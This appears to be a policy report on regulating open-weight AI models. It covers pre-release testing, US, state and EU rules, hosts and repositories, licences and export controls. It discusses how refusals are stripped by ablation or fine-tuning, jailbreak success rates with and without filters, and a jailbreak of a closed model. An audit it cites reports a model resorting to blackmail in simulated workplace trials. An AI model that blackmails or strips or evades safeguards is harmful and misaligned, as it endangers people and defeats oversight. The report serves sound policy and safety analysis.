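The main gap was that OpenAI did not disclose its internal thresholds for biology or explain how it had chosen them, though it told METR that it had fixed them in advance. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered model scored close to o3, but not how far either model was from the High threshold. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published review. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR also did not examine what might happen if, for example, a biology company with more resources than the imagined attacker retrained the model and published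 the result.

OpenAI published a study of its attempt to strip its own model's safeguards the year before Adam Hadley's article on the terrorism benchmark appeared. The article's claim that no major developer had published such an attempt is therefore wrong, although Hadley's complaint still applies to other developers. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights. Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models that year without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

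### From a result to a decision

If the altered model stays well below the threshold, publishing it is reasonable. If it exceeds the threshold in only one subject, the developer may be able to publish a reduced version, for example one with a GRAM module deleted. The reduced version needs the same test as the original, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks after Moonshot had weakened its exploit writing.

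Staged release means giving people partial access before the weights become public. A developer might begin with a few selected partners, then offer a hosted service, and publish the weights last. Casper and colleagues value this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before publishing the weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months.

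The short delays before Z.ai and Moonshot publish their weights are a limited form of hosted trial. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 during one of these delays, but Moonshot had no obligation to wait for their results or act on them. A hosted trial shows only what people do while the provider is monitoring them and the safeguards are on, so the developer still has to attack its own model to learn what people could do without the safeguards.

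Withholding the weights is the last option, and its value depends partly on what other developers do. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose that developers should have to show that a model is safe before they open it, with more access as the evidence improves.

Such tests cost money, but a basic one can be cheap. A small developer could strip its own model's refusals as cheaply as researchers did in 2023. Only models near a threshold would need the expensive version, and companies that train such models from scratch already spend far more on computing. These points partly answer the usual objection that only large companies can afford such tests. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, raises that objection to mandatory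 testing in particular.

The objection is stronger for a small company that improves someone else's large model, which may have a very capable model but little money. Government institutes could test such models at public expense. Mishcon de Reya thinks exemptions should be based on ability, but does not think AI companies should set the thresholds alone.

### The American review leaves open weights out

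In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on restricting open weights. In 2024, NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and build the capacity to act if they grew. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

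Current federal policy comes from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model. Because the test measures cyber abilities, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not count as covered.

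Nothing in the order limits it to closed models. The limit comes from a framework that officials completed in August and have kept private. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models, citing three people familiar with the policy. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

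Reviewing only closed models made some sense in August, because the best open-weight models were still clearly weaker than the best closed ones. But developers can still change or withdraw a closed model after release, and they can't do that with the open-weight models the government skips. By December, after the UK results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the relative weakness of open-weight models was also a much less convincing reason to skip them.

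The framework is hard to judge because it is secret. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right had asked the White House to publish it. Officials had shown it to selected companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

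The review of closed models may be less voluntary than its name suggests. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 served as a warning to other companies. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wide release. Such pressure works on an American company that depends on the government's goodwill.

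The US framework has much less effect on developers abroad, who publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, which are Chinese models. Even if the US government persuaded American developers to test every open-weight model before release, it would have no say over models released in China. The testing would still cover American releases, including any stronger than the Chinese ones.

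A mandatory federal test would probably need a new law. Former White House adviser Dean Ball discussed on a Lawfare podcast why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to impose one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Congress's choice between voluntary cooperation and required testing. It warns that the voluntary review could miss models if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on frontier models, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

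### State laws require disclosure

California and New York have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a report on each new model when they deploy it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so the law covers the publication of weights.

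New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. The future of both laws is uncertain because a bipartisan draft in Congress in June would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### The European exemption and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 lifts this duty if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model whose licence forbids commercial use does not qualify for the exemption, even if its weights are public.

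A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate other models. Whatever the model's licence, the developer must then run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

The computing threshold does not catch every large model. A common estimate of the computation used in training is

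$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, but according to Moonshot's technical report it uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of California's. The Commission would have to designate such a model individually.

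The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply. The Code acknowledges that developers cannot easily monitor open-weight models after release, as Özcan and colleagues explain, and encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall would stop only the official distribution, so the developer's actions before publication matter much more.

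| Rules in December 2026 | Open-weight models covered | Main duties on release |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | None, according to press reports | None |
| California's SB 53 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report, with summaries of risk assessments from large companies |
| EU AI Act, open-source exemption | General-purpose models without systemic risk | A copyright policy and a summary of training data |
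| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Testing with simulated attacks, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

### When a modifier becomes responsible

People often modify open-weight models and publish the results, so the EU also needs a rule for when they take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, they do so if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model. If they cannot find out that figure, the limit is one-third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

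Removing refusals takes far too little training to make the attacker responsible as a provider under this threshold. The fine-tuning attack in Deep Ignorance, which tried to teach a model missing knowledge, took about 0.06% of the original training, roughly 1/600 of the threshold. Removing refusals takes much less than that, and refusal ablation requires no training.

Someone who strips a model's refusals and publishes the result would therefore not normally become its provider under the guidelines. The Commission's threshold is based on the amount of computing used, which has little to do with how dangerous a modification is, though it sensibly spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes. Other laws may still punish someone who uses the stripped model for a crime. Under the AI Act, though, the original developer has to deal with the problem before release,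 and the simulated attacks it must run are an obvious opportunity to do so.

### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3's release in July led to reports that US officials were considering action against Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Google and OpenAI joined later, and the letter eventually had 235 signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising it, while Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes it as Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's letter.

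The signatories argued that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, because people can still breach or misuse it and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies control the most capable models, each company becomes a single point of failure and competition suffers. When the weights are public, many more researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

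Good evidence supports the last point. Much of the research on how refusals work and how to make them more robust depended on models with published weights. But this research mostly benefits later models. When researchers find a weakness in published weights, the developer can fix it in the next version, while attackers can use it against every copy of the current one.

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied on 27 July in the statement on Anthropic's website, where he denied seeking a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his own from competition but do nothing to stop misuse by criminals and terrorists, who are unlikely to be running legitimate US businesses. His main worry was that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the United States, whether or not they published the weights.

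To address misuse, Amodei proposed requiring developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wanted test results to settle whether open-weight models are more dangerous. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing a defence could take years.

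Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would need to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since China also has an interest in preventing them. A narrow agreement on biology is plausible, but one on cybersecurity is harder to imagine because each government may want the same abilities for its own use.

Critics were not persuaded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) claims in the rest of its headline that the company just wants to ban everything that makes such models good.

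The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Both oppose a ban, and the letter did not object to tests of the kind OpenAI had run on gpt-oss. They have largely not settled what happens when a model fails such a test. Anthropic has supported giving the government power to block high-risk releases, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The article places Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the opponents of early restrictions on the models themselves.

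A test that applies equally to open and closed models would also restrict open models more. OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and still released it, because it could rely on safeguards outside the weights. A developer that published the weights of an equally capable model could not count on those safeguards, so the same standard would require it to withhold the weights or reduce the model's ability. This would be unwelcome to companies that publish weights and would help companies like Anthropic. But it follows from a real difference in what each developer can control after release, and exempting open-weight models from the test would not remove that difference.

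### Whether weights are speech

An American law that let officials block the publication of weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. It is unclear whether the First Amendment covers model weights, which are files of numbers.

The nearest precedents concern encryption software. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code in this respect because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that limits on sharing dangerous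 weights concern what the weights do, and that courts have upheld limits of this kind even for source code.

Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models have a claim to protection as pure speech because developers build them out of human expression to produce more of it. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show that its rule served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing a pandemic would surely count as compelling, but it would be harder to prove that a particular model created the danger and that no milder rule would be enough. A published test result could be important evidence for both.

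*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though the question remains open. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, gives an example of such protections. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court quickly to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law did not protect the film. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models at all.

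A duty to test and report would be easier to defend than a licence, because the developer could publish the weights whatever the tests showed. But it could not stop a developer determined to release a dangerous model. If Congress wants the power to block a release, Vagle's approach seems safer. Even if courts decided that weights are not speech, clear criteria, a deadline and a quick appeal would protect developers from a review like the current one, whose rules most of them have never seen.

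## Controls on hosts, repositories and licences after release

After a developer publishes a model's weights, most people still get the model through other companies. Moonshot, for example, put Kimi K3's weights on Hugging Face. Fireworks, an inference provider, runs K3 on its own machines, and Microsoft sells access to that service in Foundry, its catalogue of AI models. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft handles purchasing, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks supplies the software and computing capacity. Another company may build K3 into an app for its own customers.

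| Who can intervene | What they can do | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Remove or label a model, close an account | Anyone who has a copy or finds a mirror |
| Inference provider | Filter requests, keep logs, check customers | Anyone who uses another host or their own machines |
| Cloud marketplace | Check identities, enforce its contract | Anyone who goes straight to the provider |
| App developer | Add its own filters and rules | Anyone who builds an app without them |
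| Original developer | Enforce the licence | Anyone it cannot identify or sue |

Inference providers have the most control because every request passes through their machines. But they control only the people who need a provider to run the model, and whether someone needs one depends mainly on the model's size.

### The hardware for a large model

To run a model at a useful speed, an operator normally keeps all its weights in the memory of graphics processors or similar chips. The memory they take up, in bytes, is roughly

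$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bits that store each one. Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they would take 1.39 terabytes, which would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The real files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to the chipmaker AMD (2026), because the 4-bit weights come with extra scaling numbers and some parts of the model use 16 bits per weight. K3 therefore needs at least 20 of these chips for the weights alone, and each conversation takes up further memory. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so an operator would need three servers.

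K3 uses only about 103 billion of its weights for each token. Most of the model consists of 896 "experts" in each layer, and each token goes to 16 of them. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, since the next token may need different experts and so all of them have to stay in memory.

Newer chips make this easier. AMD ran K3 on eight of its own chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, and calculated that a million-token conversation would leave more than a quarter of that memory free. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, also gives eight top-end data-centre chips as the minimum. Few individuals own that much hardware, but paying a provider to run the model is cheap by comparison. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at $3 per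 million input tokens.

By the same formula, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Rules for hosts could therefore affect most users of K3 but hardly any users of a small model.

### Filters and logs at the large hosts

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs many open-weight models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) lists models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. AWS can run classifiers on customers' requests and the models' answers, ask customers to explain suspicious use, and suspend those who break the rules or don't reply. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that the classifiers may also cover models that customers have fine-tuned on Bedrock, so AWS could still filter a model whose refusals a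 customer has weakened there.

However, AWS monitors some closed models more closely. According to the newer AWS page, it keeps all traffic on Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some customers, and keeps flagged traffic on OpenAI's closed models for the same period. AWS exempts gpt-oss by name, and the page lists no such storage for the Chinese models. This is probably because Anthropic and OpenAI can make monitoring a condition of access to their closed models, whereas AWS can download gpt-oss like anyone else.

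Microsoft filters more by default. The older version of Foundry checks requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and checks requests for jailbreaks. Microsoft's *Kimi K2.6* confirms that these classifiers also cover Moonshot's open-weight model of that name. But customers can switch the filter off for a particular deployment, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. The violence category includes weapons and terrorism, but none of the four categories covers breaking into computers. So a Foundry customer could leave every default filter on and still have much less protection against cyber misuse than Fable's classifiers provide.

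K3 may not get even these filters. Microsoft applies them to models that Azure sells directly, but Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* describes the Fireworks service as a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems. A customer who finds K2.6 and K3 in the same catalogue could easily assume they have the same protection.

Filters of this kind can help considerably. AppSOC, a company that sells security testing for AI, tried to jailbreak DeepSeek's R1 on Microsoft's cloud. The attempts worked 37.6% of the time without the filters and 5% with them. With the filters on, AppSOC still found very high failure rates in some critical areas.

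### One model on two hosts

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit, shows how much a host can change a model's apparent safety. It tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and on the provider Together, which ran the official weights without one. The test prompts were 250 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| | Moonshot's service | Together |
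|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |

Moonshot's service blocked 11.5 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than K3 did on its own, but also 66 points more of the harmless ones. Agarwal attributes these refusals of harmless prompts to the filter rather than to K3, because most of them were empty answers. On its own, K3 distinguished fairly well between unsafe and harmless prompts. Testing only Moonshot's service would therefore overstate how cautious the downloadable model is.

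The two services differed in reasoning as well as filtering. K3 reasoned before it answered on Moonshot's service but not on Together, which makes other results in the audit harder to interpret. In a simulated workplace, for example, K3 resorted to blackmail in 4% of trials on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on Together, and either the filter or the reasoning could explain the gap.

Agarwal's audit was also subject to account controls. It used an OpenAI model to grade answers about dangerous biology, and OpenAI revoked the auditor's access for prohibited biological use. The ban came up to two days after the requests that led to it, and OpenAI had not blocked any answers at the time. A provider can evidently detect and act on this kind of use, but it may not be able to tell a safety test from an attempt to build a weapon.

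### Ways around a strict host

The simplest way to avoid a host's filter is to use a different host. K3 had seven providers on the first day, so users could choose between them, and harmless users had a reason to avoid a filter that blocked 70% of harmless-sounding tests. Competition therefore pushes hosts towards weaker safeguards unless filters become more precise or a rule applies to every host. A national rule would not cover hosts in other countries, which can serve customers over the internet.

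Some hosts advertise their models' lack of safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a company that sells access to mainstream models and to models with their safeguards removed, including one of the latter that it commissioned. Volunteers published 73 repackaged versions of that model after its release.

Customers can also rent servers and install the weights themselves. The cloud company knows who pays, but it does not normally read what the customer asks the model. Governments have considered limits on such rentals, mainly to control who can train large models.

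Compression reduces the need to rent hardware, but K3 already stores most of its weights in 4 bits, so compressing it further would save less than with older models. Storing them in 2 bits would roughly halve the files, which would then fit on about ten 80-gigabyte chips, probably with some loss of quality. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes running K3 more cheaply on second-hand servers with a large amount of ordinary memory, instead of on a cluster costing more than $100,000. That would be too slow for a business with many customers, but an attacker who needs one answer may not mind. As memory gets cheaper, smaller organisations will also be able to run today's largest models.

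Self-hosting also has legitimate uses. Hugging Face had to turn to GLM-5.2 to investigate its July breach, a task that covered more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded that hosted services should keep their safeguards and that defenders should have their own vetted model ready for work those services reject. A rule that required every copy of a model to run behind a filter would remove that fallback.

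### Removing models from repositories

Hugging Face forbids some kinds of model, but it mostly waits for users to report them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 text models on the site without working safeguards, of which Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5%. The total includes base models that never had refusal training, such as an early Mistral model with about 20 million downloads, so it overstates how many models people have deliberately stripped of safeguards.

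10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards someone had removed. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. The two studies cover different periods and use different definitions, so their nearly equal totals are a coincidence. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the results and did not check its accuracy by hand. It also counted repositories, so the same weights can appear more than once.

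Removing the original model achieves little once copies exist. Each original had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, usually under other people's accounts. One account with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but further copies made from those 936 remained available. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had also spread to five other sites.

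The same has happened with image models. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 models advertised for uses that the main sharing sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. About 41% of these models were mirrored copies. Of the 8,318 on one archive site, 997 had already been banned from the site where they first appeared. When the image-model site Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, many models moved to the archive the next day. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes an organised effort to save more than 5,000 models and re-upload them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

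Repositories can do more before anyone has copied a model. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, whereas it removed only about five to ten models a month. Sites could also share information about banned models, as Wang and colleagues recommend. A list of known files would not be enough, because compressing a model produces a different file. Descriptions don't always help users and moderators either, since 80% of the Hugging Face repositories that stored files for the archive site had an empty description or none.

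Three accounts published 52% of the repackaged text models, while the originals came from at least 1,055 accounts, most of which published only one. 10a Labs therefore regards repackaging as the step in the supply that depends on the fewest people. Acting against repackagers would remove far more copies than pursuing the original authors, but the effect might not last, because much of the repackaging is automated and someone else could take it over.

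Even a temporary effect could be useful, because convenience seems to matter a lot. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use stripped models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. This growth coincided with the rise of a registry from which people can install a model with a single command, and started months before an automated tool sharply increased the supply of stripped models. If that registry and the largest repositories refused stripped models, determined users would still find them, but many casual developers would probably use something else.

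### What licences forbid

A licence sets the conditions on which a developer lets others use its weights. The licence Moonshot AI published with Kimi K3 allows people to use, change and sell the model. They have to obey the law, but the licence does not list prohibited uses or ban removing the safeguards.

The main restrictions in K3's licence are commercial. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially if its corporate group has earned more than $20 million in any 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to someone who uses K3 privately and shares nothing with others.

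Moonshot could use the rule for large hosts as a safeguard by refusing an agreement to any host without filters and account checks. It does not seem to have done so. Together AI has a partnership with Moonshot to serve Kimi models, but Agarwal found no filter on K3 there.

MiniMax's licence requires users to follow a policy on prohibited uses as well as the law. Users who train another model with MiniMax's and distribute it must put "MiniMax" at the start of its name. This makes a modified model easier to trace, but only if the person who modified it obeys the licence. The licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack, who is already willing to break the law.

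The copyright holder can enforce a licence in court, though it is unsettled whether and how far copyright protects weights. A takedown notice is cheaper than going to court. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) explains that anyone can send a complaint to a platform, whose agent then decides what to do. A notice can get a public copy removed, but the developer can't report a private copy it doesn't know exists.

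Licence violations are common. Lin and colleagues studied web applications that offered services such as sexual role-play and malicious code, and found that people were breaking the licences of at least 25.5% of the open-weight models behind them. Özcan and colleagues argue that licence terms are hard to enforce, citing the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited. There seems to be no prominent case of a developer going to court over a harmful use of its open weights.

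Hosts are better placed to enforce restrictions because they know their customers and can cut them off. Databricks, a data and AI company, forbids its customers to use Kimi models to build competing models, a restriction that K3's public licence lacks. Microsoft's terms for Foundry give xAI, the developer of the Grok models, the right to enforce its own usage policy against Microsoft's customers. A developer can therefore enforce its rules more effectively through contracts with hosts than through a public licence.

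### Who pays when a model causes harm

Most of these contracts pass responsibility down to the user. Moonshot supplies K3 without warranty and disclaims liability for damage. AWS makes its customers responsible for what they and their own users enter into Bedrock and for what the models produce. These terms bind the companies that accept them but not outsiders, such as a hospital that someone attacks with the model's help.

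That outsider would have to rely on general law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away a model with its refusals removed would probably escape liability, while a company that sells access to it might not. Under the AI Act, by contrast, removing refusals takes too little computing to make anyone a provider.

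The hospital would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused its loss. Both are difficult to prove when a criminal chose to attack, and a court may decide that a model which does what its user asks has no defect. Liability is more promising against companies that deploy a model carelessly, for example by putting one stripped of its safeguards in an app for teenagers. These companies can be identified and located, have money, and can add safeguards cheaply. Often none of this is true of an anonymous uploader, which is another reason to concentrate on hosts and app developers.

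### Encrypting the weights

Some proposals would let people download a model without being able to read its weights. The developer would publish an encrypted file and release the key only to approved chips. A chip would first prove that it was genuine and running approved software, then decrypt the weights in a protected area that its owner could not inspect. The approved software could include classifiers, and the owner could not switch them off or alter the weights to remove refusals.

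Cloud companies already offer "confidential computing", in which processors and some data-centre graphics chips keep a customer's data hidden from whoever operates the machine. Protecting a model from the machine's owner is harder, because the owner can open the case and has unlimited time. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker who decrypted a model's weights once could publish them, and anyone could then run the model without the protected hardware. Nobody has shown that such hardware can protect a widely distributed frontier model against determined owners.

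A locked model would also lose much of what makes open weights valuable. Researchers could not study its internals, and businesses could adapt it only in ways the developer had approved. It would be closer to a closed model that runs on the customer's premises. Encryption lets a developer offer more access to a model it would otherwise keep closed, but it cannot restrict Kimi K3, whose weights are already public and unencrypted.

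## Export controls, bans on foreign models and limits on chips

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American and European rules for developers have little force. Governments elsewhere can still use trade law to restrict what their own companies export, buy or host, and to limit who gets the chips needed to train new models.

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system for technology with both civilian and military uses. Some of the rules also apply inside the country. If a company in California gives controlled source code to an employee on a work visa, this counts as an export to the employee's home country.

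Such a system works best when the sender knows the recipient and can wait for permission. A developer that publishes weights doesn't know who will download them, and every recipient can pass them on. US rules also exempt software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exception to First Amendment values of free access to information. The Biden administration's January 2025 control on model weights covered only closed models, as Just Security noted. BIS never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026.

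### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the licence requirement as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

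The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and reported that weaker ones could do the same, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if the finding is correct, the order cut off access to Fable over something anyone could already do with a downloaded model.

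On 26 June, the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for tests. The order led to stronger safeguards within three weeks, which was possible only because Anthropic still controlled every copy of the model.

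The legal basis was weak. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order covered every foreign person, even though the second power applies only to those countries.

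It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user receives the model's answers but not its weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access. This suggests that BIS did not already have that authority.

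The department could argue that having access to a model is equivalent to receiving it, because users can distill it. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing because the rules on foreign nationals inside the country cover source code but not finished programs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. It considers access to the weights much more likely to count as a release of technology. The law therefore applies more clearly to transferring unpublished weights than to using a chatbot.

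In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the required process for identifying an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later, before a court had settled the question.

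### Where controls can still work

Such a letter could not have recalled Kimi K3, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and other companies were running their own copies within a day of the model's publication.

The June order may also have made open weights more attractive. Foreign companies that had just lost access to Fable had good reason to want a model that no government could switch off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Fable went offline and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware.

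In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints, where a developer or user depends on something that few others can supply. Before publication, everyone depends on the developer for the weights, and the developer depends on large numbers of advanced chips, many of them designed in the United States. After publication, trade controls can still affect the hosts and servers that the largest models need, but they have almost no effect on a small model already downloaded to a laptop.

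### Bans, purchasing limits and sanctions

The release of Kimi K3 prompted calls to bar American companies from using Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies a possible legal tool, the Commerce Department's programme for information and communications technology that poses a foreign security risk. The department could use the programme to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China.

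A ban on foreign AI models could name particular developers, such as Moonshot, or cover every model that met a technical definition. There are precedents for both. In 2024, the US Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help Russia's intelligence services. In January 2025, the department restricted a whole category of technology, connected vehicles from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control.

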